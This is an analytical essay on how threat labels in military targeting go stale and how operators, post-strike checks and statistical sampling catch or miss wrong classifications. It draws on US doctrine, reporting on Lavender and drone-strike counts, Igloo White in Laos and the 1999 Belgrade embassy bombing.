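# Keeping Threat Categories Accurate in Military Targeting When Automation Replaces the Human Operator

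## How does something become a target, and what does the operator do?

Military targeting is the process of choosing what to attack, matching a weapon or other means to it, and assessing the result. Before anyone fires at a person, vehicle or building, a person or an automated system has put it in a threat category, a label such as "hostile" or "military facility" that marks it as something armed forces may attack. These labels go out of date when, for example, soldiers leave a barracks, a farmer buys an old army truck, or a ministry turns a depot into offices.

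Operators, the people who watch the sensor, approve the attack or release the weapon, have always done part of the work of noticing when a threat category is wrong. One argument in the debate over military AI holds that they keep categories accurate by comparing them with what they find, and that if armed forces remove operators, the job of correcting errors moves to software, databases and the staffs who maintain them. The February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, has made the question of who would notice errors without operators more than theoretical. This section starts with how something ordinarily becomes a target, because the operator is only one of many people who handle the label along the way.

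### A building gets a label

This section uses the example of a hypothetical two-storey building on the edge of a provincial town, where an army ran a vehicle workshop for years before moving out and a trade school moved in. It follows the American targeting process, which is public in unusual detail. Other countries' processes are similar. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) condenses several published doctrines into setting goals, developing targets, executing the mission and assessing it.

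US intelligence agencies label the building long before any crew hears of it. They keep a database of facilities, and each record has a code for what the facility does. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) lists the codes for facilities that are normally protected, such as 49630 for technical and trade schools and 43410 for hospitals. (The Joint Chiefs issued a newer edition in 2021, so details may have changed.) The Defense Intelligence Agency supervises the offices that write these records and checks the records for wrong codes, wrong coordinates and duplicate names. If somebody sent in a correction when the school opened, the building has a school's code and belongs on the no-strike list. If nobody did, the database still lists it as a military workshop.

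From there a candidate moves through a series of lists, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the US doctrine for targeting, defines:

- The target development nomination list holds things that somebody has proposed and that meet basic criteria.
- The candidate target list holds those that analysts are still working up and that nobody has yet validated.
- The joint target list holds validated targets that forces may engage without special limits.
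- The restricted target list holds valid targets with conditions attached, for example a ban on cluster munitions.
- The target nomination list holds what one part of the force wants to hit in a given period, often a day of air operations.
- The joint integrated prioritized target list is the ranked list that the commander has approved.

Unlike all of these, the no-strike list holds things that forces may not attack under international law or their own rules. An attack on a listed site is therefore not always a breach of law, as one ally stated in a reservation to the targeting doctrine of NATO (2016).

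A proposed target can go through two reviews, vetting and validation, before it is added to the joint target list. In vetting, which is optional, intelligence agencies recheck what the target is and does. In validation, a board checks that it serves the commander's objectives and complies with the law and the rules. The Joint Chiefs of Staff reserve vetting for targets that the commander thinks are likely to be wrongly described or to serve civilians as well as soldiers, because vetting everything would overwhelm the analysts and take attention from the risky cases. This is a sensible use of scarce people, but it means that the labels someone already doubts get the closest scrutiny. An old workshop with a tidy file may never be vetted because nobody doubts its label.

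### Six steps from detection to assessment

When the building's turn comes, the force works through six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, and assess. Planners devised the sequence mainly for targets that turn up during operations. Planned targets go through it too, but for them, according to the doctrine, the steps "simply confirm, verify, and validate previous decisions".

In the find step, sensors pick something up and analysts assess it. They can treat a new detection as a potential target, keep looking because they do not know what it is, or conclude that it is not a target and either drop it or add it to the no-strike list. This step can therefore assign a label. The workshop already has a label, so the staff only have to match the building to its record.

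**Fix.** Analysts determine an object's exact location and obtain positive identification, which means that observation of the object itself, by eye, by radar or through its electronic emissions, supports the claim about what it is. A tank's shape largely shows its function, but a building's shape shows less. An analyst can match a building's roof, outline and coordinates to the file and still not know who uses it. Allies also disagree about when positive identification must take place. Italy entered a reservation to NATO's doctrine, holding that only dynamic targeting, which deals with targets that appear too late for the planned list, always requires it during execution.

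**Track.** Sensors stay on the target. This step offers the best chance of recognizing the school, because a few mornings of watching would show teenagers arriving with bags. But sensors are scarce, and doctrine generally assigns them first to targets that are about to move or vanish, which a building won't do.

**Target.** Operations staff validate the target again, compare it with the no-strike list and apply the rules of engagement, the directives on when and within what limits forces may open fire or continue firing. They also estimate collateral damage, the incidental harm to people and things that are not lawful targets. For this estimate, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's no-strike instruction calls for imagery no older than 90 days, which the commander may extend to 180 if intelligence shows no sign of change in the civilian objects nearby. According to a footnote, this limit sets no standard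 for how often the intelligence database should be updated. The instruction also treats positive identification as mainly the responsibility of someone other than the analyst who makes the estimate. An analyst who accepts the label "workshop" will therefore look for schools around the building rather than check what the building itself is.

**Engage.** The order goes to a crew. Identification is supposed to continue until impact, so that a change on the ground can still stop the attack. A pilot or drone operator with a good camera may see that a site listed as a vehicle park is a basketball court. The crew of a ship that launches a cruise missile from hundreds of kilometres away has no such view and relies on the label it received. One aircraft with both sensors and weapons can carry out the first five steps and the initial assessment by itself, with a much shorter approval process, so its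 operator may be almost the only check.

**Assess.** The crew or an analyst confirms that the weapon hit and makes a first estimate of the damage. A longer assessment follows, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff list four products of it: battle damage assessment, an assessment of how well the munition worked, collateral damage assessment and recommendations on whether to attack again. None of the four is a judgment on whether the original label was correct. The collateral damage assessment could expose a wrong label if its writers look at who was in the building as well as at damage to the houses next door.

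The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe a separate process for changing the label afterwards. When a protected site loses its protection, analysts create a second record with a "hostile" code beside the civilian one. Normally only the regional commander or a delegate may approve the change, with exceptions for urgent strikes on confirmed military use and for troops under fire. If after 12 months the site shows no sign of returning to its old function, commands should work with the analysts to delete the civilian record, leaving only the military one, though the analysts keep reviewing the site. Adding protection is easier, because a command may put an unverified site on the no-strike list while it looks for confirmation. For the trade school, though, somebody first has to notice that it exists and submit its name.

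### What the law hangs on the label

The category assigned to a person or object determines what an attacker may lawfully do to it. Under the principle of distinction, forces may direct attacks only at combatants, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying or capturing it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. To show how circumstances matter, the Joint Chiefs of Staff give the example of a school, which becomes a military objective if enemy troops take up positions in it and may stop being one if they abandon it. States also define military objectives differently. The United States includes objects that contribute to an enemy's capacity to sustain the war, which the treaty text does not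 mention.

The second duty is to take precautions in attack. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that it is. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff likewise make feasible precautions the responsibility of everyone from commanders to weapons operators. They define "feasible" as what is practicable on the information reasonably available at the time. If nobody had reason to question the stale workshop file, and nobody could practicably have checked it, the people who approved the strike may have broken no law, even though the pupils in the building were civilians.

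The label also determines who counts as a civilian in the proportionality test, which forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. Planners cannot include people they do not know are there.

Article 50 of the protocol requires an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian to treat that person as one. Article 52 applies the same rule to objects that normally serve civilians, such as schools, houses and places of worship. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual rejected such a presumption in 2015, but a 2023 revision tells commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available indicates a military objective. The no-strike instruction already had a similar rule for schools and clinics inside military bases, which forces must assume are genuine unless they confirm otherwise.

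The presumption applies only when somebody doubts, and this weakness bears directly on the operator's role. A crew that sees bicycles by the door has a reason to doubt, but a planner working from a database record with a definite code and good coordinates does not.

### Who decides, and who can still stop it

Software already handles labels along much of this route, and it is useful to distinguish two kinds. A decision-support system finds, ranks or recommends targets, but a person formally decides. Once someone activates an autonomous weapon system, it selects and attacks targets without further human action. Blanchard and Bruun place autonomous weapons only in the execution phase, whereas decision support can be used in nearly every phase, from drawing up target lists to assessing damage after an attack.

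Israel's "Where's Daddy?" is an example of decision support. According to press reports, it uses mobile-phone location data to alert operators when a person already on a target list reaches a particular place. The alert gives the person's location, while the judgement that he is a target comes from elsewhere. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) point out in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* that armed forces have used simpler tools of this sort for decades, for instance to detect objects in the sky for air defence. They also distrust the word "support" because it presumes that the software strengthens human judgement, and in some reported cases the software seems to have weakened that judgement.

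A false identification by a decision-support system does harm only if a person accepts it and acts on it, whereas one by an autonomous weapon leads to an attack unless something interrupts it. People still decide what counts as a target for an autonomous weapon, but they do so earlier and in general terms, when they write the target profile, the set of sensor readings that the weapon treats as a target.

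A second set of terms describes the operator's role. A person in the loop must approve each attack. A person on the loop can only intervene to stop one. A person out of the loop has no part in the attack after activation. The crew of the US Patriot air-defence missile system can be in or on the loop. In manual mode, the operator decides whether to engage. In auto-fire mode, the system engages by itself, and the crew can only supervise and intervene. A landmine's user is out of the loop, and some classifications count mines as autonomous weapons even though they contain no AI. An anti-vehicle mine's threat category is any weight that sets off its pressure plate, which includes a school bus.

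Patriot also shows why systems are hard to label. Blanchard and Bruun argue that configuration, rules of engagement and command arrangements can determine whether a given machine works as decision support or as an autonomous weapon, so classifying it requires knowing how a force is using it at the time.

All three positions describe the moment before an attack, when the operator checks whether the label is right. Much of the policy debate has also concentrated there. Nadibaidze and colleagues observe that the UN talks on autonomous weapons have long focused on the tail end of the targeting process. The demand for meaningful human control, that people have enough understanding, time and power over an attack to be answerable for it, developed in that setting. But an operator can also find out after the attack whether the label was right. In the example, a drone crew that stays overhead and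 sees rescuers carry out students learns something that was not in any file. This comes too late for the trade school, but it may help protect other former workshops whose records are just as old, if the crew reports it and someone with authority over the database acts on the report. The argument about removing operators concerns both checks, but the later one is easier to lose without anyone deciding to, because switching a weapon to automatic fire settles who approves the shot but not who examines the damage afterward.

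## What does it take to keep a threat category accurate?

A drone crew that watches rescuers carry students out of a former army workshop learns that one label was wrong. To learn whether the category "military workshop" has become unreliable in general, a force needs many such findings from checks that do not depend on the label, and a rough idea of how often it expected the label to be right.

### Calibration, and what it is easy to confuse it with

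A category is well calibrated when its label is right about as often as people expect. If planners act as if "military workshop" were right in 19 cases out of 20, but it is right in only 12, the category is badly calibrated. A label that is often wrong can still be well calibrated if everyone knows how often it is wrong. For example, staff who know that an informant's tips are right about 60% of the time can ask for a second source before anyone attacks.

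The American target lists described earlier show that a board has validated a target, but not how often validated targets turn out to be what the file claims. Occasionally a file does include a confidence rating. The Intercept's *Manhunting in the Hindu Kush*, an article based on leaked US documents, describes a 2012 request to kill Qari Munib, an alleged Taliban subcommander in Afghanistan. At the bottom of the page, a bar titled "Confidence Level" runs from one to ten and is marked between nine and ten. To check whether such ratings were calibrated, someone would have to collect all the requests rated nine or ten and count how many of the dead were the people named, and The Intercept reports no such count.

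Trust calibration is how closely a person's reliance on a system fits the system's real accuracy. It can be perfect while the threat category is wrong. Software may match a building to its database record correctly every time, and a planner may be right to rely on the match, but if the record is nine years old, the building may now be a school. Crews also sometimes ignore a sound category because the same equipment gave false alarms last year.

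In *Human Autonomy Teaming and AI Metacognition in Maritime Threat Assessment*, Schulze, Gallant and colleagues (2026) gave 35 people, mostly students, 12-minute scenarios with 30 vessels to classify as friendly, uncertain or suspect. On average, participants rated their confidence in their own classifications at 74 out of 100 and classified about 81% of the vessels correctly. Comparing these figures gives only a rough measure of calibration, since a rating of 74 need not mean that someone expects to be right 74% of the time. The researchers plan to study trust separately, in later experiments where participants will have help from software that estimates its own reliability.

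The researchers could score every answer because they had defined a suspect in advance as a vessel with at least five suspicious features out of seven. One feature was whether the vessel's identification signal was on. The experiment measured whether people applied these criteria correctly. It could not show whether vessels that meet the criteria are hostile, which is what an armed force needs to know.

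The ground truth that matters for targeting is what the target really was, established independently of the label. Engineers often use the term for something weaker. *Analyzing Errors in Controlled Turret System Given Target Location Input* (Karlson, Ban and colleagues, 2024) describes ground truth in the testing of image-recognition software as the class labels and outlining boxes attached to the test pictures. Precision is then the share of the software's detections that agree with those annotations, and recall is the share of the annotated objects that the software finds. If an annotator mistook a farmer's truck for a military one, the test counts the same mistake by the software as correct.

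### How a correct label goes wrong

A label can be right on the day someone assigns it and wrong later because the object has changed. The workshop that became a trade school is the plain case. People change under their labels too, particularly when the label is really attached to something they carry. Lavender is software that, according to press reports, the Israeli army used to mark suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, partly through their phones. Common Dreams, summarising an investigation by +972 Magazine, quotes an intelligence officer on what happened when a marked man had given his phone to a son, an older brother or a stranger. The army bombed the new owner at home with his family, and the officer said that most of Lavender's mistakes were of this sort. (The Israeli military denied at the time that it used AI to identify people as militants.)

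In other cases the enemy changes behaviour and the criteria no longer fit. Suppose analysts treat trucks that drive at night without lights as military. Once fighters notice, they start to travel by day among market traffic, while farmers who are afraid of aircraft may start to drive in the dark. The rule now picks out the wrong trucks, even though every individual record is up to date.

Jatho and Kroll (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence*, explain why software handles this badly. A recognition system applies patterns that were programmed into it or extracted from data, and given a scene that fits none of them, it still produces an answer. They add that training a model on one kind of image distortion, such as rain on the lens, can bring it up to human performance on that distortion without helping it with any other. Recognition software has improved a good deal since 2022, which helps with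 problems like rain on the lens, but a criterion that the enemy has learned to avoid meeting will fail however well the software applies it.

A category can also fail when objects and habits stay the same but the base rate, the share of real threats among everything screened, falls. This happens when a front line moves on and leaves a checkpoint among returning refugees, or when a staff that has been screening known suspects begins to screen a whole town.

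Each of these cases requires a different recalibration. An outdated record needs a new label, an obsolete rule needs new criteria, and a lower base rate calls for a higher threshold of evidence before the force applies the label. But all three failures produce the same finding after an attack, that the people killed were not threats, so a staff that learns only that its labels are wrong more often than before does not yet know what to change.

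### The same test with fewer threats

The effect of the base rate is easy to underestimate, because the test itself performs exactly as before. Bayes' rule gives the probability that something is a threat once a test has flagged it:

precision = (base rate × share of threats flagged) ÷ (base rate × share of threats flagged + (1 − base rate) × share of non-threats flagged)

In a hypothetical example, a force screens 10,000 people in each of two places with a test that flags 90% of threats and 5% of non-threats. Half the people in the first place are threats, compared with one in twenty in the second.

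| | Half are threats | One in twenty is a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Real threats | 5,000 | 500 |
| Threats flagged | 4,500 | 450 |
| Non-threats flagged | 250 | 475 |
| Everyone flagged | 4,750 | 925 |
| Precision | 94.7% | 48.6% |

More than half of the people flagged in the second location are harmless. An operator who looks at one flagged person sees the same signs as before, and past experience with the test suggests it is reliable.

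This test flags 90% of threats and 5% of non-threats, so a flag multiplies the odds that a person is a threat by 18. Even odds become 18 to 1, but odds of 1 to 19 become only 18 to 19, slightly worse than even. To get back to 18 to 1 in the second place, the force would have to cut the share of non-threats it flags from 5% to about 0.26% while still catching 450 threats. It would then wrongly flag 25 people instead of 475. In practice, a stricter threshold would also miss more real threats.

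A drop in the share of people the test flags is a warning sign that a staff can see without carrying out a strike. The test flags 47.5% of people in the first location and only 9.25% in the second. A staff that knows the test's error rates can work backwards from the second figure to a base rate of 5%. This method fails if the enemy has changed its habits, because the test's 90% detection rate and 5% false-positive rate no longer hold. A staff under orders to deliver a fixed number of targets may also react to the drop by loosening the criteria, which lowers precision further.

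The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, found that in 30 days of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The board put the ratio of friendly to enemy objects at 4,000 to one. Patriot's largely automatic operating protocol suited heavy missile attacks, in which most fast objects coming toward a battery would be hostile, and the army had trained crews to trust the software. Patriot classified one friendly aircraft as a ballistic missile and another as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and three airmen died.

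Two mistaken engagements in 41,000 sorties is an error rate of about one in 20,000, which would look very good in a test report. But the board's summary lists only eleven engagements, nine against missiles and two against friendly aircraft. The board blamed other problems besides the high ratio of friendly sorties to missiles. The electronic system that identifies friendly aircraft worked very poorly, and some batteries had weak links even to their own headquarters. Its recommendations still included giving operators more oversight and control, with new software, displays and training to match.

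### What it costs to notice

Suppose now that labels in some category used to be wrong 10% of the time, and for whatever reason the figure has risen to 20%. How many strikes must someone check to notice? Manufacturers face the same question about defective parts, and NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page in the engineering statistics handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives a formula for it. Two choices go into the formula. One is how often the staff will tolerate a false alarm when nothing has changed, here 5%. The other is the power, the chance of noticing a real rise, here 80%. The corresponding values from the normal distribution are 1.645 and 0.842, so the number of checks is

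N = [(1.645 × √(0.1 × 0.9) + 0.842 × √(0.2 × 0.8)) ÷ 0.1]² ≈ 69

Among 69 checked outcomes, the staff would expect about seven wrong labels at the old error rate and about fourteen if the rate doubled. They would raise the alarm at eleven, and would still miss a real doubling one time in five. For a 90% chance of catching the same change, NIST's worked example requires 102 checks. A recommended correction for small samples adds ten checks to either figure. At an error rate of 10%, NIST advises making at least 50 checks before relying on the approximation behind these figures.

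Sixty-nine outcomes is a small number if a force checks every strike, but a force that independently checks one strike in twenty needs about 1,380 strikes to collect them. At 20 strikes a day, that takes more than two months. At an error rate of 20%, 276 of those strikes hit the wrong target, 138 more than at the old rate. Strikes also continue while assessments are pending. If each assessment takes five days, the force makes another 100 strikes before the last result is in, and 20 of them hit the wrong target.

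Small rises in the share of wrong flags take far more checks to detect than large ones. Detecting a rise from 10% to 15% takes about 253 checks, or some 5,000 strikes if the staff checks one in twenty. A collapse like the one in the table, where the share goes from about 5% to 51%, shows up almost at once. Two or more wrong outcomes among five chosen at random are already strong evidence that the share has risen, and a collapse this severe would produce that result about 83% of the time. Checking one strike in twenty is therefore enough to catch such a collapse within about 100 strikes, but far too little to catch slow drift. Drift may also be confined to one part of a category. If only the records of former army buildings are becoming less accurate, the staff needs 69 checks of strikes on that kind of building, because a sample spread over all targets would make the change harder to detect.

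If a sample of other strikes shows that records of a certain kind and age are often wrong, staff have reason to recheck all such records before the next attack, because the sample cannot show whether a particular workshop has become a school.

All this assumes that a check establishes ground truth, and post-strike assessment often doesn't. Video taken after an explosion can show damage and bodies, but rarely who the dead were. The source of the leaked documents told The Intercept that confirming an intended target's death could take days of monitoring communications and talking to informants on the ground, and that none of these methods was perfect. The same crew could review the same video more quickly, but that check would not be independent, because the crew already knows what it expected to hit. Soldiers who reach the site can photograph bodies and collect documents, and they can question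 anyone they capture rather than kill.

The best-known wartime audit of a targeting system took place before the strikes. According to +972 Magazine (2024), about two weeks into the war in Gaza, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected. They judged that it had identified affiliation with Hamas correctly in 90% of cases, and the army then approved its sweeping use. The sample was large by the formula above, but the staff checked Lavender's output against their own reading of intelligence, which may have the same gaps. The sample also measured precision at only one moment. The magazine's sources said that after the approval nobody had to check why the system had selected someone or examine the raw data behind the choice, so a later fall in precision could have gone unnoticed. Even if precision stayed at 90%, about 3,700 of the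 37,000 people whom Common Dreams reports the system marked would have been marked wrongly.

### Feedback from strikes is partial

Checks after strikes are also incomplete, because a force can assess only what it has attacked. In the second column of the table, 925 of the 10,000 people are flagged. If the force attacks all of them, post-strike assessment can in principle sort them into 450 threats and 475 others. It gives no information about the 50 threats that the test missed or the 9,025 people it correctly did not flag.

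The force therefore has no direct measure of recall. In the ship-sorting experiment, by contrast, the researchers knew what every vessel was. When participants called a vessel a suspect, they were right 90% to 96% of the time, depending on the scenario, but they found only 60% to 75% of the suspects. Had the researchers examined only the vessels labelled as suspects, they would have seen that the labels were usually right but not how many suspects the participants had missed.

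A force learns of some missed threats when a fighter nobody flagged attacks a patrol. Commanders hear of such an attack the same day and are asked to explain it. Missed fighters who never attack go unnoticed, and a wrongly killed civilian may go unreported if nobody on the attacking side visits the site. Because the force hears more about missed threats than about wrongful killings, it plausibly adopts looser criteria for labeling someone a threat over time. The ship sorters tended to make the opposite error, choosing the less threatening label when they were wrong, but the simulation didn't expose them to attacks as a result.

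A staff could fill the gap by examining a random sample of the people and objects that it screened and did not flag. This would add work for analysts who already have too much to watch, and surveillance of apparently harmless people raises its own objections. Without the sample, the staff cannot tell from strikes alone whether a drop in precision comes from a lower base rate or more false alarms.

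Even among attacked targets, those that get a proper check are seldom a random sample. A strike near a town with journalists and a hospital draws more outside reporting than one in a mountain valley. Investigators who examine only the strikes that draw complaints will find a high share of errors in those cases and learn little about the rest.

### When the count confirms the label

Post-strike assessment makes calibration worse if the assessors use the original label to decide who the dead were. In 2012 the New York Times reported that the Obama administration's method for counting drone-strike deaths in effect treated all men of military age in a strike zone as combatants, unless intelligence cleared them after their deaths. ProPublica's *Dissecting Obama's Standard on Drone Strike Deaths* quoted an anonymous official who said the report was "not wrong" about a narrower situation. If a group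 of such men were in a house where the US knew people were building bombs or planning an attack, the administration assumed all of them were involved. ProPublica could not establish whether the method was new or whether it applied outside the CIA. CIA officials were uneasy about it, and The Intercept (2014) repeats one official's complaint that people counted corpses without being sure whose they were.

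When the government first published totals for its strikes outside war zones, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2016) wrote that men of military age could be non-combatants and denied that officials considered all such men near a target to be combatants. This denial is compatible with the anonymous official's account, since he described an assumption about men in particular houses. According to a summary by the American Society of International Law (ASIL), the government reported that 473 strikes between 2009 and 2015 killed 2,372 to 2,581 combatants and 64 to 116 non-combatants, which makes non-combatants roughly 2% to 5% of the dead. Independent estimates of non-combatant deaths that ProPublica cited in 2012, for a shorter period, already ranged from the high double digits for Pakistan alone to the high triple digits with Yemen and Somalia included.

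The gap for 2016 alone was smaller. The government reported one non-combatant death in 53 strikes, while the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, in a report that Airwars carries, recorded four to six civilian deaths in 49 strikes. ODNI's *Summary of 2016 Information Regarding United States Counterterrorism Strikes* (2017) nevertheless stated that officials had found no discrepancies with credible reporting by non-governmental organisations. If officials judge the credibility of outside reports partly by whether they agree with the government's own assessments, the lack of discrepancies confirms very little.

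The most detailed evidence of a label confirming itself comes from documents leaked to The Intercept about Operation Haymaker, an American campaign against al Qaeda and the Taliban in north-eastern Afghanistan in 2012 and 2013. Over five months, 27 airstrikes killed 155 people whom the military recorded as "enemy killed in action". Nineteen were "jackpots", the intended targets. The source, an unnamed member of the intelligence community who had worked on such missions, said that the military labelled the dead as enemies unless evidence proved otherwise, even when nobody knew who they were.

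This one person is the only source for the general rule, but one of the slides supports it. The slide's summary of a drone strike aimed at Qari Munib records one enemy killed, but lists confirmation that the man was Munib as pending. Some days later, NATO announced that an Afghan and coalition force had killed Munib in an operation after the drone strike. If that is accurate, the drone killed someone else, whom the military had already recorded as an enemy.

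Haymaker also included 27 ground raids over the same five months. The raids led to 61 captures, 13 of them jackpots, and two deaths. By the military's measure, jackpots divided by missions, the airstrikes did better than the raids, at 70% against 48%. That measure leaves out everyone else the missions killed or captured. It also doesn't reflect how much more a force can learn from a raid than from an airstrike. The force can question a man it seized wrongly and release him, and his case can show which piece of intelligence was wrong.

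The invented numbers show how far such a counting rule can understate mistakes. Suppose the force kills all 925 people flagged in the second column of the table and records each as an enemy unless contrary evidence turns up, which happens for one wrongly killed person in twenty. It will then record about 24 mistakes instead of 475, and a precision of 97% instead of 49%. If the chance of contrary evidence stayed the same, the record would still show the error rate rising tenfold from the first place to the second, from about 0.3% to 2.6%. But a commander who sees 97% has little reason to ask about the trend. American counts of trucks destroyed in Laos during the Vietnam War raised a similar problem, with claims that exceeded the evidence on the ground.

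A sound checking procedure does not help if nobody acts on the results. Middle East Eye, reporting testimony Israeli soldiers gave Haaretz in 2024, describes the standard procedure in Gaza, in which troops photograph bodies and collect details when possible, and intelligence staff then check whether the dead were militants. One of them said that a division had announced more than 200 militants killed, but the check confirmed only ten as known Hamas operatives. The rest were not necessarily civilians, since a fighter may be missing from the files or a body may be out of reach. AFP's *Israel army pushes back against media report on Gaza civilian killings* reports that the Israeli military rejected Haaretz's account. Truthout's *Israeli Newspaper Haaretz Details Israeli Forces' Use of Kill Zones in Gaza* quotes an officer from an earlier Haaretz investigation who said that in practice a terrorist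 was anyone the army had killed where its forces operated. That investigation, *Israel Created 'Kill Zones' in Gaza*, compared an army announcement that aircraft had killed one terrorist after a rocket launch with video of the incident, which showed four men walking in civilian clothes.

A result like ten confirmed out of 200 could have prompted the division to change its criteria, but only if it reached someone willing to change the rule about whom soldiers could shoot. In testimony reported by Middle East Eye, a soldier recalled that when someone pointed out that a man they had killed was unarmed and looked like a civilian, the others shouted him down, and the commander told them that anyone who crossed the line was a terrorist.

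## How have people caught or missed wrong classifications?

In the incident the soldier described, someone noticed that the dead man was unarmed and said so, but nothing changed. Kevin Baker argues in *Kill Chain* (2026), an Artificial Bureaucracy essay about the Minab strike, that organisations with formal procedures depend on people who see when a category no longer fits. He supports this with examples from American air campaigns before AI targeting. Histories and official testimony partly support him. Somebody usually had evidence that the label was wrong, but that person was seldom the one who released the weapon, and the evidence often didn't reach anyone who could use it.

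### Counting trucks in Laos

In late 1967 the US Air Force began to use a system of electronic sensors called Igloo White to find North Vietnamese supply trucks on the Ho Chi Minh Trail, a network of roads and paths through the jungle of southern Laos. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Igloo White* describes how aircraft dropped sensors along the trail and an orbiting aircraft relayed their signals to a surveillance centre in Thailand. Correll's *Igloo White* puts the number of sensors at 20,000. Computers at the centre used the sounds and vibrations the sensors detected to predict where a convoy would be, and strike aircraft went there.

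The staff labelled a pattern of noise and vibration "truck", and after the attack they labelled an explosion "truck destroyed or damaged". The North Vietnamese could trigger the sensors without trucks. According to Artificial Bureaucracy, they played recordings of engines, drove animals past the sensors and hung buckets of urine in trees to set off the chemical detectors. *The War against Trucks* (Nalty, 2005), an official Air Force history, reports a North Vietnamese general's claim that his side could recognise a sensor drop by the aircraft's shallower dive, and so knew where to look for the devices.

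Baker writes that nobody in the process could look at what the system was sensing. According to Nalty's history, however, analysts eventually had microphones that they could switch on to listen. Gunships, which were slow aircraft with infrared and low-light sensors, could also see trucks at night. But crews who bombed sensor-derived coordinates in the dark often saw only the flashes of their own bombs. Major General Alton Slay, the Seventh Air Force's operations chief, doubted that anyone could prove this technique had destroyed a single truck.

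The Seventh Air Force claimed about 46,000 trucks destroyed or damaged over four dry seasons, more than 19,000 of them in 1970–71. By the estimates that Nalty cites, North Vietnam acquired fewer than 6,000 trucks a year from 1968 to 1970. These figures do not necessarily conflict, because the claims include damaged trucks, which could be repaired and hit again. Baker's essay gives stronger evidence of overcounting, including a CIA report that one year's claims exceeded its estimate of all the trucks in North Vietnam. Daytime reconnaissance flights also failed to find the wrecks, and airmen invented a creature, the Great Laotian Truck Eater, to explain where they had gone.

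The CIA and the reconnaissance crews had evidence that contradicted the Air Force's own truck count. The Air Force tightened its criteria, but this removed only 1,500 trucks, less than 8%, from the 1970–71 total. The change could not achieve much because analysts still had little beyond tallies of explosions. Outside evidence was also hard to interpret. North Vietnam ordered many more trucks in 1971, but Nalty thinks it was more likely preparing for its next offensive than replacing heavy losses, because 80% of the Soviet-supplied vehicles arrived at least six weeks before that attack.

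The invasion of South Vietnam in March 1972 exposed what the sensors had missed. General Lucius Clay, who commanded the Pacific Air Forces, asked how his staff had overlooked so many tanks, trucks and guns. C. V. Sturdevant, one of his analysts, replied in May that the estimates had been wrong because the sensors covered only the roads that the Air Force knew about. Strikes on those roads could not have revealed the others. The correction came more than three years after the campaign in Laos began in October 1968, and by then the campaign was over, so it changed no strikes.

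### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia over Kosovo, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The target file listed the building as the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, an agency that supported the Yugoslav military. That July, CIA director George Tenet (*DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing*, 1999) and deputy secretary of defence Hamre (*Defense's Hamre on Inadvertent Bombing of Chinese Embassy*, 1999) explained the mistake to Congress. Beijing has rejected the claim that the bombing was an accident (Los Angeles Times, 2000). So does a joint investigation by the *Observer* and the Danish newspaper *Politiken*, which Wikipedia's *United States bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade* summarises. If the bombing was deliberate, it is not an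 example of a mistaken label.

According to the official account, an intelligence officer had the agency's street address but needed coordinates, and none of three maps showed the building. The officer estimated its position with a technique that the US military teaches for locating distant points during land navigation, which is too imprecise for bombing. The estimated position was that of the embassy, about 300 metres from the real headquarters.

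People at three CIA meetings reviewed the proposal, and nobody asked how the officer had found the location. The file contained no warning, so reviewers at US European Command and on the Joint Staff assumed the location was accurate. Their database check compared the coordinates on the target sheet with those a mapping analyst had entered for the same target. Tenet called this process circular, and Jon Lindsay, a US Navy intelligence officer during the Kosovo war who later wrote a book on military information systems, calls it circular reporting. Artificial Bureaucracy quotes him as writing that the pile of supporting documents "created the illusion of multiple validations".

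A hypothetical example shows how much the independence of checks can matter. Suppose one identification in five is right before any review (odds of 1 to 4), and passing a sound, independent check multiplies those odds by four. Passing three such checks raises the odds to 16 to 1, a 94% chance that the identification is right. If the second and third checks merely repeat the first, the odds are even. A commander who sees three approvals cannot tell from the file whether the label has a 94% or a 50% chance of being right.

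The separate search for protected sites nearby failed for a different reason. The embassy had moved in 1996, but every database that mentioned it still gave the old address, about four miles away. Wikipedia's article, which cites officials interviewed by the *New York Times*, says a similar British list had the same error, so checking that list would not have helped. In USINFO's *May 10 Background Briefing on China Embassy Bombing*, a Pentagon official said that a 1992 map showed no building on the new site and a 1997 map showed an unnamed one.

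American officials had visited the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, some CIA employees knew its address, and a 1997 intelligence report included it, but nobody had entered it in the databases. The reviewers were looking for a procurement agency, so they didn't consult the people who knew where the embassy was.

One officer did doubt the label. He came across the target by chance and remembered from a few years earlier that the agency's headquarters was a block away. On 4 May he telephoned an officer at the task force in Naples to say so, and that evening he found information that tended to confirm his memory. He did not know that the building was already on the target list, and he left for training on 6 and 7 May without passing the information on. When he returned on Friday afternoon, he learned that the attack was due that night. He could not reach his first contact, and a second officer in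 Naples told him that the aircraft was on its way.

Accounts of that last call differ. The people in Europe said they understood him to mean that the building still belonged to the agency and was a legitimate target, even if it was not the headquarters. In Lindsay's version, as Baker retells it, somebody asked him specifically about collateral damage, and he had no concerns about it. His doubt was about the building itself, not harm to its surroundings, so a truthful answer could not stop the strike. He also never suspected that the building was an embassy. Tenet acknowledged that the doubt did not reach senior managers who might have intervened, and the following year he praised the officer for raising it.

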